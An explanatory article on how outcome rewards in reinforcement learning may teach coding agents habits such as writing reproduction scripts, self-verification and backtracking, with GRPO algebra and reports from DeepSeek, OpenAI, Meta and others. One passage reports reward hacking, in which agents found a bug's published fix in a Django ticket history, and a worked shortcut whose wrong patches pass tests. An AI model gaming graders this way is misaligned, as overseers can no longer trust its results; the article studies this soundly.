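# Problem-solving habits that coding agents learn from outcome rewards

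## How a coding agent is trained on results alone

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to search and edit the files of a software project, run commands and read the output. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the finished code passes a set of tests, not on how the agent produced it. Yet developers report that these agents start to write their own tests, reproduce a bug before fixing it, check their work, abandon bad ideas and think for longer. It is an open question whether the reward taught them these habits and, if it did, how a score based only on the result could do so.

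### One bug, from report to reward

Suppose a small Python calendar library has a function, `add_months`, that moves a date forward by a number of months. A user complains that adding one month to 31 January 2024 crashes the program, because the code tries to create the date 31 February. The user expected the last day of February.

The agent receives this complaint as text, together with a fresh copy of the repository (the project's folder of code) in a container, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. The scaffold connects the model to the container. It consists of the prompt, the tools, and the loop that passes commands to the container and outputs back to the model. Scaffolds can be small. The agent in *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 8,100 training tasks, has only a file editor, a search tool, a command line and a submit command. *Training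 Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop in which each turn holds one piece of reasoning and one command. The session ends when the agent submits or runs out of turns.

The agent searches for `add_months` and opens the file. It writes a short reproduction script that adds a month to 31 January, runs it, and gets the crash that the user described. The agent then edits the function so that the day never exceeds the length of the target month, reruns the script and gets 29 February. Next it runs the project's existing date tests as regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken working code. One fails because the edited code looks up the length of "month 13" whenever someone adds a month to December. The agent fixes the December case, confirms that the tests pass, deletes its script and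 submits.

A rollout, which many papers call a trajectory, is everything from the first search to the submission, including the reasoning and every tool output. *FC-SWE* (2026) uses similar boundaries for an attempt, which starts from the original state of the repository and ends once the submitted patch (the set of changes to the code) has been judged.

That verdict comes from the grader, a program that turns the finished attempt into a reward. It relies on hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while working. Jain and colleagues take many of theirs from a project's history, choosing tests that fail before the human fix and pass after it. Other hidden tests pass both before and after the fix, and check that the agent's changes haven't broken anything that worked. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the grader out of the container until the agent has finished. The grader in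 *CUA-SWE* (2026) starts from a clean copy of the project, applies only the permitted edits, rebuilds the program and then runs the tests, so that leftovers from the agent's session cannot affect the score.

For the calendar bug, the hidden tests might try 31 January in an ordinary year and in a leap year, 31 August, and a date in December. The reward is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a rule like this, with a five-minute limit on the tests. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses +1 and −1 instead, which makes little difference. A reward based only on the final result is called an outcome reward. When the grader computes it by running the submitted code, it is also called an execution-based reward.

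The reproduction script did not affect the reward. A rollout that guessed the same patch immediately, with no script and no tests, would also have received a reward of 1.

Most of the work discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant, to train the model on such scores. The model attempts the same bug several times from the same starting state (eight times in Together AI's training run, ten in that of Golubev and colleagues, and 32 in that of Ye and colleagues). Because the model picks its words partly at random, the rollouts differ. If three of eight pass, training makes what the model wrote in those three more likely and what it wrote in the other five less likely, by an amount that depends on how far each reward is from the group's average. The adjustment covers everything the model wrote in a rollout, so when a rollout passes, the reproduction script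 and any pointless detour get credit along with the decisive edit.

If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from the task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this holds even when the rollouts differ greatly in debugging quality. Careful debugging earns no credit if all eight rollouts fail. Ye and colleagues therefore keep only tasks that a screening model sometimes but not always solved.

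### Five habits, defined so that one could count them

The claim that "the agent learned to check its work" is hard to test until someone decides what to count. Here, a habit is a pattern of action or reasoning that recurs across rollouts. The table gives a working definition of each of the five habits and applies it to the calendar bug.

| Habit | What counts as an instance | In the calendar rollout |
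|---|---|---|
| Writing and running own tests | The agent writes code that exercises the project's code, and executes it | The short script for 31 January |
| Reproducing before fixing | The agent makes the reported failure occur before its first edit to the source code | The crash appears, and only then does the edit follow |
| Backtracking | The agent abandons a line of attack and returns to an earlier point | None: the agent repaired its faulty edit and kept the approach |
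| Self-verification | The agent runs or reasons through a check on its own work before submitting | The rerun of the script, and the date tests |
| Longer deliberation | The agent produces more reasoning, or takes more steps, than in comparable rollouts | Visible only next to other rollouts |

The habits overlap. When the agent reruns its script after the edit, it is both running its own test and verifying its work, so adding up the counts would include that action twice.

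The choice of measure also matters. Ye and colleagues count the distinct verification commands that an agent executes after its last edit, which leaves out every check between edits. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) measures the share of a run that goes to validation. If an agent's rollouts grow from 30 steps to 60 while its checks go from three to four, it verifies more by count but less by share. Similarly, Together AI's agent took more steps as training went on but thought less at each one, so whether it deliberated longer depends on the unit of measurement.

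Backtracking is probably the hardest of the five to count. The file editor in Together AI's setup has an undo command, which is easy to count. But an agent can also retype the old code, or drop a hypothesis in its reasoning without touching a file. In those cases, a person or another model has to read the rollout and judge whether the agent backtracked.

The submitted patch cannot replace the full record of what the agent did. Golubev and colleagues forbid their agent to add tests to the repository, and advise it to use a temporary script instead and delete it before submitting. An agent that follows this advice may test heavily without leaving any trace in its patch.

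### What "without demonstrations" can mean

A demonstration is a worked example that developers train a model to imitate. Many reports stress that nobody demonstrated the habits, but that claim covers quite different situations.

In the strictest case, reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with no imitation stage in between. The usual example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. A weaker version starts from a model that already follows instructions and perhaps reasons at length, and adds no demonstrations of the agent task. Together AI and its partners trained DeepSWE-Preview this way. Together AI describes the agent as trained "from scratch", but it started from Qwen3-32B, which already had a thinking mode that some earlier training must have produced.

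A cold start, a short round of imitation before reinforcement learning begins, is weaker still. Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. Training the model to imitate 6,548 of its own successful rollouts raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. They used no stronger model as a teacher, but they collected the rollouts with a worked example in the prompt, in which an agent repairs a faulty prime-number program. The agent runs the program to see the bug, fixes it, runs it again and then goes through a checklist to make sure it has reproduced the error, confirmed the fix, considered edge cases and run the existing tests. The researchers removed the example from the prompt for the later training, but the model was still exposed to the demonstration indirectly,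 because the rollouts it imitated had been produced with the example in the prompt.

For many commercial agents the recipe is undisclosed, and outsiders cannot place them on this scale at all.

Training on results alone differs from training by imitation. Jain and colleagues, for example, trained an agent on 3,321 successful rollouts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that agent writes reproduction scripts, it may have copied the habit from Claude rather than learned it from rewards.

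Even a base model has seen bugs reproduced, repaired and retested many times in its pretraining text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as "behavior cloning" on material such as web text, and programmers have done a great deal of testing and debugging in public. Jain and colleagues observe that bug reports by humans often include failing tests and execution traces. Saying that a model learned a habit "without demonstrations" can therefore only mean that nobody picked out examples of the habit for this training.

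An agent's prompt may already ask for the habits being studied. Golubev and colleagues give their agent a list of advice: write a script that reproduces the error ("usually a very good first step", in capitals), rerun it after the edit, think about edge cases, and make sure that the existing tests pass. *OmniCode* (2026) prints a prompt with nearly the same sequence for SWE-agent, a well-known scaffold. The prompt for a smaller scaffold in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) is milder, telling the agent to reproduce or understand the issue "when possible". An agent that reproduces bugs under such a prompt is following instructions. Training may make it comply more often, but that is a different finding from an agent discovering the practice unprompted.

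Golubev and colleagues report a failed rollout from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct before any agent training. Given a bug report, the model planned to reproduce the error, identify the cause, fix it, verify the fix, and run the existing tests. It then failed because it put several commands into a single turn, which the scaffold does not accept. The plan cannot have come from reinforcement learning, but the example does not show whether it came from the model's earlier training or from the prompt.

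### Four explanations for a habit that grows

Suppose an agent reproduces bugs in a third of its rollouts early in training and in nearly all of them at the end. Four different explanations could account for the increase.

The habit may help solve the task. In the calendar case, running the date tests exposed the December fault, so rollouts that include this step should pass the hidden tests more often, and training will reinforce them. If this is right, an agent prevented from using the habit should fix fewer bugs.

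Alternatively, the starting model may already have had the habit, and training amplified it. If so, different starting models should end up with different habits after the same later training. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) offers some support for this. When a model got an extra round of training on filling in missing code before the same agent training, the finished agent made 7.4 edits per solved task instead of 3.3, and its rollouts ran 23.6 steps instead of 15.1.

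The prompt or the optimiser may also have produced the habit. The optimiser converts rewards into changes to the model, and its settings can favour some rollouts for reasons unrelated to good debugging. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with every step beyond the tenth. In the first stage of their training, a rollout that passed after 25 steps kept only half its reward, so the reward did not depend on the result alone. Their method also gives longer rollouts more weight in each update. Together AI excludes from training any rollout that hits its limit on time, steps or length. Rules like these can make agents take more or fewer steps, whether or not the extra steps help.

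Finally, the habit may be rewarded because the grader is flawed. Hidden tests are meant to check whether an agent solved the problem, but an agent can sometimes pass them without working out the solution, which is called reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that found the published fix for a bug outside the material meant for the task and built their patch from it. One agent read the change history of the relevant ticket for Django, a web framework. A measure of how much an agent reads before its first edit would count this as thorough research. Ye and colleagues try to prevent such shortcuts in advance by having an agent search each task for leaked solutions, and they reject the tasks where it finds a usable one.

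More than one of these explanations can hold for the same habit. The model may have learned about reproduction scripts from web text, the prompt may have included an instruction to write one, and training may have reinforced the habit because rollouts with the script passed more often. Explanations can also differ between habits in the same agent. Its reproduction scripts might help it pass, while its long deliberation is a by-product of the optimiser. An increase in how often a habit appears is consistent with all four explanations, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the reward, the starting model, the prompt or the grader while holding the rest fixed.

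## Why a reward on the result can strengthen a habit

The calendar agent got no separate reward for writing its reproduction script, but training can still make such scripts more common if rollouts that contain one pass more often than rollouts without one. We can use a little algebra to work out how strong this effect is and when it fails.

### The push on one habit

Suppose that an agent, having read a bug report, writes a reproduction script with probability p and otherwise goes straight to the edit. Let a be its pass rate when it writes the script and b its pass rate when it doesn't. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected reward is

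pa + (1 − p)b

Training does not set p directly. It adjusts the model's weights, which give each option a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The natural scale for such a score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and has no upper or lower limit. A small step in log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times the size of the step, and each unit of p is worth a − b in expected reward. The slope of the expected reward in the log-odds is therefore

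p(1 − p)(a − b)

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO move the weights along an estimate of this slope without needing to know a or b. For each rollout, the algorithm multiplies the reward by the direction that would have made the rollout's choice more likely. In log-odds, that direction is 1 − p for a rollout with the script and −p for one without. On average, rollouts with the script contribute p × a × (1 − p) and those without it contribute (1 − p) × b × (−p), which add up to the slope above. Subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change this average, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out, so an algorithm may compare rewards with their mean instead of zero.

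Rare habits grow slowly. If scripts raise the pass rate from 25% to 75%, the slope is 0.125 when the agent writes them half the time, but only about 0.005 when it writes them 1% of the time. The same step in log-odds also raises p less when the habit is rare, so p grows roughly 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%. At p = 0 the slope is zero, however useful the habit would be. Language models seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a habit that appears once in a thousand rollouts will be missing from more than 99% of groups of eight, and the model can learn nothing about the habit from those groups.

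A useless habit has a equal to b, so it gets no systematic push in either direction. A harmful one gets pushed down.

The pass rates a and b are whatever the grader reports, and the formula does not account for why one is higher. Suppose that careful debugging produces a correct patch 60% of the time, and that its incorrect patches always fail the hidden tests. A shortcut produces a correct patch only 30% of the time, but half of its incorrect patches pass. The shortcut then passes 65% of the time, compared with 60% for careful debugging, so training will favour it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) says that GRPO "does not decide truth by itself", since it takes its rewards from the checker.

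### When several habits compete

An agent usually has more than two ways to proceed. The push on each option is its probability multiplied by the gap between its pass rate and the agent's overall average, so the best option can gain slowly for a long time if it starts out rare. In a hypothetical case, an agent reproduces the bug first in 5% of rollouts and passes 90% of those. In 70% of rollouts it edits first and runs the existing tests afterwards, passing 60%, and in the other 25% it guesses, passing 10%. Its average is 49%, so both of the better options gain, but the second-best gets almost four times the push of the best because it is so much more common.

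Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this situation for a simplified model that first picks a reasoning pattern and then answers. They prove that training settles on the pattern with the highest success rate. This happens quickly if the starting model's average success rate is already higher than that of every pattern except the best. If the second-best pattern's success rate is above the average, training can take extremely long when the best pattern is rare at the start. A cold start can shorten training by making the best pattern more common.

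Their result for training with a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, shows how the outcome depends on that model. At the optimum, each pattern's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(success rate/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaled so that the total is 1. A pattern that starts with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero. If β is 0.1 and one of two patterns has a success rate 50 percentage points higher, the odds of the better one grow about 148-fold, which would take it from 1% of rollouts to 60%.

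The proofs assume that each pattern's success rate stays fixed during training, so the model improves only by choosing better patterns. In experiments on arithmetic puzzles and competition mathematics, Chen and colleagues found that each pattern's success rate often stayed about the same while the mix of patterns changed a lot. The assumption looks weaker for coding agents, because an agent may learn to write better tests as well as to test more often, and better tests would raise the success rate of attempts that use testing.

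### Eight rollouts of one bug

GRPO's comparison within a group comes down to one number for each rollout, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The same number applies to every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the rollout. The original version also averages over the length of each rollout, which introduces a length bias.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the calendar bug. It writes a reproduction script in four of them, and three of those pass. One of the other four also passes. The mean reward is 4/8 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

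| | Passes | Failures | Sum of advantages | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rollouts with a script | 3 | 1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Four rollouts without one | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.5 |

The update makes script-writing more likely. Its size matches the formula, since p(1 − p)(a − b) is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.25. The one rollout that wrote a script and failed reduces the probability of script-writing, but the three that wrote one and passed increase it by more.

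Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the general version in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. If a trait appears with probability p, the expected advantage of a rollout is (1 − p)(a − b)/σ with the trait and −p(a − b)/σ without it, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They apply this to logically correct reasoning and conclude that rewarding only the final answer makes such reasoning more likely. Their proof assumes a large group and that correct reasoning leads to a rewarded answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The second assumption fails in the shortcut example above, so by the same algebra, training would strengthen the shortcut there.

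Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success on a hard task a large advantage. If only one of eight rollouts passes, its advantage is about +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces everything in the successful rollout, including any pointless detours.

### Causes, coincidences and shared weights

Comparing finished rollouts may not show whether writing a script helped, because the agent might write scripts when it already understands the bug and would have passed anyway. Policy gradients largely avoid this problem. For a given context, a random draw determines whether the agent writes a script next, and that draw is independent of how easy the rest of the task will be. The rollouts therefore act as a small randomised experiment on whether writing a script helps.

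*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that when the only reward is for success at the end and each action has a fixed result, a step's advantage equals the change it makes to the probability of eventual success. The paper also shows that, with a large group, GRPO's average update credits steps in proportion to their advantages, even though GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same number. This happens because the chance effects of the other steps cancel out over many rollouts.

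A hypothetical case shows how this push differs from a raw comparison of pass rates. Half of an agent's rollouts find the right file, and 80% of those pass. The other half edit the wrong file, and 20% of those pass. The agent writes a script in three quarters of the rollouts that find the right file and one quarter of those that don't, but the script has no effect on whether a rollout passes. Rollouts with a script will pass 65% of the time and those without one 35%, a 30-point gap that the script doesn't cause. The expected push on the script is zero, because at the moment the agent chooses whether to write it, the chance of passing is the same either way.

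Scripts would still become more common in this example. As the agent learns to find the right file in 90% of rollouts, it would more often reach the point where it writes scripts, and their share would rise from 50% to 70%. A habit can therefore become more common because the agent has improved at some other skill.

It also takes a lot of data for luck to cancel out. Suppose a habit is useless, half of all rollouts pass regardless, and four rollouts in a group of eight show the habit. The passes will split evenly between the two halves in only 27% of such groups. In about one group in seven, the half with the habit will be ahead by two passes or more by chance, as in the worked example. The other half is just as likely to have a lead that large, so the errors tend to cancel over many groups, but not exactly, and a useless habit can still become more or less common. Small benefits are hard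 to distinguish from this noise. If a habit adds five percentage points to the pass rate, it would take about 200 such groups, or 1,600 rollouts, before the effect was twice the standard error.

The formula also treats each habit as independent of the others. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so an update that makes reproduction scripts more likely may also make long explanations or redundant file listings more likely, even if they have no effect on the result. Shared weights can also help a habit spread from one kind of bug to another.

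How far habits carry over to unfamiliar problems is uncertain. Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that make a small string function return a given output. On problems like those in training, it worked backwards through the function 85% of the time. On three of four harder sets, it did so less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings, often until it reached its length limit. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 6% on the most unfamiliar set. The reward had strengthened the better strategy in situations the model met during training, but the model did not reliably use it elsewhere.

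The mix of training tasks also affects the counts. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment with two types of algebra problem, each suited to a different style of reasoning. The model learned to use the style that suited each problem, so when 90% of the problems were of the first type, about 90% of its reasoning was in the matching style. Similarly, if most of the bugs in training are easy to reproduce, the agent might learn to reproduce bugs most of the time.

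### When checking pays

So far, we have assigned numbers to a and b. For self-verification, we can work out what determines the gap between them. Suppose an agent writes a patch, runs its own test on it, and revises the patch if the test fails. In this example, where all the rates are hypothetical, the test flags 60% of wrong patches and 10% of right ones. When the agent revises a flagged patch, it repairs a wrong one 40% of the time and breaks a right one 50% of the time.

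| Per 1,000 bugs | First patch right half the time | First patch right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong patches caught and repaired | +120 | +24 |
| Right patches flagged and spoiled | −25 | −45 |
| Right after the check | 595 | 879 |

Checking raises the weaker agent's success rate from 50% to 59.5% but lowers the stronger agent's from 90% to 87.9%, because the stronger agent has few wrong patches to fix and many right ones to break. If a patch is right with probability q, checking fixes 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the wrong patches and breaks 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the right ones. It therefore raises the success rate when 0.24(1 − q) is greater than 0.05q, which is true when q is below about 83%.

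The break-even point depends on the quality of the tests. It would fall to about 71% if the tests either caught only 30% of wrong patches or raised false alarms on 20% of right ones. Tests that the agent writes itself are especially at risk of missing wrong patches, because the patch and the test can be based on the same misunderstanding. An agent that believes one month after 31 January should be 2 March will write a test that checks for 2 March, and its wrong patch will pass. An agent that investigates a failed test before changing the code may recognise most false alarms. If it never spoiled a right patch, checking could lower its success rate only by using up time.

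In terms of the earlier formula, a − b is +9.5 points for the weaker agent and −2.1 points for the stronger one. If the two were the same agent at different stages of training, an outcome reward would first strengthen checking and later weaken it as the agent's first patches improved. An agent that could tell hard bugs from easy ones would do better by checking its work only on the hard ones. The fact that a strong model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rarely writes tests is therefore not by itself a sign of carelessness.

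Checks also take time, steps and space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. If checking causes 16% of the weaker agent's rollouts to hit a limit before submitting, and those count as failures, the advantage of checking disappears. Together AI leaves such rollouts out of the update, so they don't count against checking. Even if checks caused 30% of rollouts to run out of time, lowering overall success to about 42%, the remaining rollouts would still succeed 59.5% of the time, against 50% without checks, and training would still favour checking. The step penalty that Golubev and colleagues used instead tends to discourage checking. If checks stretch a passing rollout from 10 steps to 25, the penalty halves its reward, which far outweighs a 9.5-point gain in the success rate.

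Pang and Wang offer some evidence that limits on answer length affect which strategy a model learns. When they cut the limit on each answer from 8,000 tokens to 5,000, their model worked backwards more often and guessed less. They attribute this to a tight limit favouring steps that rule out many wrong answers at once. By that reasoning, a short limit should favour one well-chosen test over a dozen routine ones, though their experiment used string puzzles and did not involve testing.

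### Credit over long rollouts

A real rollout contains many more decisions than these examples. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to individual steps, cites a SWE-bench setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a rollout fails because of one bad edit at turn 60, a useful script written at turn 5 gets the same negative advantage as the edit. Averaging over many rollouts still gives the right signal, but the noise grows with the number of decisions. Using a scaling argument rather than a measurement, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower with 100 turns than with one. The survey also links this noise to the "echo trap", a failure in which agents settle into repetitive behaviour because training cannot distinguish productive actions from redundant ones.

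Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is, mostly because they start from different assumptions. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded rollouts, scoring only the outcome instead of every step increases the data needed by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. In their bound, the data needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 60 multiplies it by 216. The result depends on coverage, meaning that the recorded rollouts must include the choices a better agent would make. If a better agent would reproduce a certain bug in 80% of rollouts and the recorded agent did so in 1%, coverage is worse by a factor of 80. If the recorded agent never reproduced the bug, the result gives no guarantee.

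In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to agents that gather their own data during training, and again find that learning is feasible under assumptions about coverage. But they also show that length is not the only source of difficulty. They construct a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes needs exponentially more attempts than learning from step-by-step rewards as the number of features that determine the reward grows.

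The most pessimistic result is in *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), which compares a reasoning chain to a production line where inspectors see only the finished item. Emadi assumes that each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work by a constant factor, and proves that information about an early step then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps after it. If each step preserves 90% of the signal, about 1.5% is left after 40 steps. Running more attempts in parallel helps only a little when their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.25, any number of attempts is worth at most four independent ones. Emadi notes that this setting does not meet the conditions under which Jia and colleagues found outcomes sufficient.

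Applied to coding agents, Emadi's model would predict that a reward on the result teaches habits used late in a task, such as running the regression tests before submitting, more easily than early ones, such as reproducing the bug. But the assumption of steady blurring is doubtful for reproduction scripts, because the script stays in the container and the agent can rerun it 40 steps later with the same result. Its influence need not fade like that of a passing remark in the agent's reasoning.

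The credit due to one step can be measured directly, but this takes a lot of computation. Zhang shows how to do it by restoring the exact state before the step, running the original action and an alternative from there, and continuing both in the same way. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the step's causal effect. For a coding agent, this means copying the container as well as the conversation. Logs alone may not be enough, because Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the result, and two opposite causal explanations produce identical logs. This problem is smaller for an agent in training, because its choices depend only on its own context and chance, but it applies fully to an analyst who has only part of the record.

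Several methods from 2026 are designed to credit each step separately during training, but they would treat a reproduction script differently from one another. *ProCredit* (2026) runs the acceptance checks on intermediate states and credits each turn with the resulting change in progress. A script that leaves the project's code untouched would probably change none of those checks, so the later edit would get the credit. *GraphHCA* (2026) compares the estimated probability of success before and after a step, so it could credit the script as soon as it made a correct fix more likely. Estimates for single steps are noisy, so finer credit is not always better. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes step-level credit with credit for the whole rollout. It reports the highest average success among the methods it compared,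 but on simulated household and shopping tasks that don't involve debugging code.

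## What developers report from their training runs

Most claims that coding agents learn good habits from outcome rewards come from the developers who trained the agents. These developers run reinforcement learning for days or weeks, read some of the rollouts, and notice that the model has begun to test its code or question its first idea. Unlike most outsiders, they can examine a model at any stage of its training. But their training setups differed widely. Some developers started from a base model and others from a model that already reasoned at length, and several rewarded more than the result.

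| Model | Starting model | Reward | Habits claimed | Evidence for the habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model | Correct answers or passed tests, plus correct format | Reflection, verification, longer reasoning | Word counts, a length curve, an excerpt |
| OpenAI's o3 (February 2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Slow programs written to check fast ones | An excerpt |
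| Meta's Llama3-SWE-RL-70B (February 2025) | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Similarity to the human patch | Reflection, trying alternatives | Excerpts |
| DeepSWE-Preview (July 2025) | Qwen3-32B in thinking mode | Passed tests | Edge-case scripts, regression runs, more thinking on harder steps | Excerpts, rough token figures, curves of length and steps |
| Cursor's Composer (October 2025) | An unnamed open-source model | Only partly disclosed | Complex searches, linter fixes, unit tests | One sentence |
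| Cursor's Composer 2 (March 2026) | Kimi K2.5, after more pretraining and some imitation | Code quality and behaviour, minus a length penalty | Parallel tool calls, repeated summaries, some unwanted habits | Descriptions |

### Checking without running code

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Meta's model could not run code while working on a problem, so any checking they did was in their written reasoning.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. A program compared each answer with the known solution, or compiled the model's code and ran it against a set of tests. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning between the required tags. The researchers prompted it to think before answering, but gave it no advice about checking or reflecting.

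Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer. To see whether the model was reasoning differently, three experts listed ten words that signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training.

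The list also contains "but" and "however", which are common in any long text. Guo and colleagues describe their measure both as a count and as a frequency. If they counted the listed words in each response, the count would rise sixfold for a model whose responses grew from 1,000 words to 6,000 with no change in style.

The word "wait", a more specific sign, was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this sudden rise an "aha moment". In their example, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait.", declares an aha moment and goes back to the original equation. The model backtracked without being prompted to. The excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so it doesn't show whether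 starting again helped.

The sudden rise in "wait" may also be partly due to a setting that the developers changed by hand. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to this change. "Wait" became common at about the same time. The higher limit gives a model room to start again, and attempts that would have hit the old limit can finish and earn a reward.

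Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero developed its strategies autonomously, but they also conclude that its base model had already seen a lot of written-out reasoning, which let it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. The base model's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with a large amount of mathematics and code, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Their conclusion is close to saying that training amplified an existing habit, and other researchers have since found reflective phrases in the answers of base models.

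Transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero, are weaker evidence of habits learned from outcome rewards. Its developers took successful attempts by R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them in a natural first-person style, and trained the base model to imitate the results before reinforcement learning. They preferred examples that included reflection and verification, and they warn that the vivid reasoning in R1's answers mainly reflects their own engineering.

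R1-Zero's reflection did little to improve its performance on real software projects. It solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but more conventional later training, solved 42.0%. The gap was much wider on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, where R1-Zero scored 50.0% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 36.2%. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software projects because evaluating each attempt takes so long.

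Similar reports came from a project whose grader never ran any code. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug reports from GitHub. Each prompt contained one bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and the model answered once, giving its reasoning and then its edits. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Otherwise, the reward ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the text of the patch matched the human developer's. A patch that fixed the calendar bug with an `if` statement would earn a lower reward if the human had used `min`, even if both worked equally well.

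Wei and colleagues nonetheless report "aha moments". In one excerpt, the model is looking for why a program loses the single quotes in certain comments. It suspects one line, decides it is harmless, and then finds a similar line elsewhere that could be the cause. In another excerpt, it considers several ways to write a short function before choosing a simple loop.

The model never saw a test result and no test affected its reward, so it can't have learned to reflect from tests during this training. It may still have learned to reflect because doing so helped it write patches closer to the human ones. Or it may have reflected before this training, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had already been through instruction training. The excerpts all come from the trained model, so they don't show whether its reflection changed.

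The scores are also inconclusive, because much of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. When Wei and colleagues gave each model the right files and a single attempt, the starting model fixed 5.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and the model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 34.8%. But the starting model put only 12.2% of its edits in the required format, compared with 95.6% for the trained one. Among correctly formatted edits, the starting model fixed about 44% and the trained model about 36%. This comparison favors the starting model if fixes for easy bugs were also easier to format. A fairer comparison is with a version trained by imitation, which got the format right 96.2% of the time and fixed 29.6% of the bugs, about five points fewer than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

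For the project's best-known result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, the model wrote 500 patches for each bug, and the scaffold ranked them using 30 reproduction tests that the model had also written. Wei and colleagues find it remarkable that a model trained only to repair code could write these tests. But the scaffold prompted the model to write them, so they are evidence that it can write tests, not that it does so habitually. Increasing the number of tests to 20 improved the score moderately, from 38.8% to 41.0%, and ten more tests added nothing.

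### Checking by running code

Models that can run code have better ways to check it. Contest problems usually need a fast algorithm, which is easy to get subtly wrong. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, reports that its o3 model often wrote a second program that tried every possibility, which made it too slow to submit but simple enough to trust. The model then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the answers. In the one example that OpenAI prints, the model tested its solution on random strings of one to four letters and found no mismatches.

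This kind of check avoids some of the weaknesses of tests that an agent writes for itself. The agent doesn't have to work out the expected answers by hand, and two programs built in different ways rarely contain the same coding mistake. The check doesn't catch a misreading of the problem, because both programs are based on the same reading.

OpenAI presents these checks as a replacement for a procedure that its engineers built by hand for an earlier model, o1-ioi. They had prepared that model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, along with programs that generated and validated test inputs. The engineers' software grouped candidates that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and chose what to submit. The system scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. o3 later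 scored 395.64 on the same problems under the same limit, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

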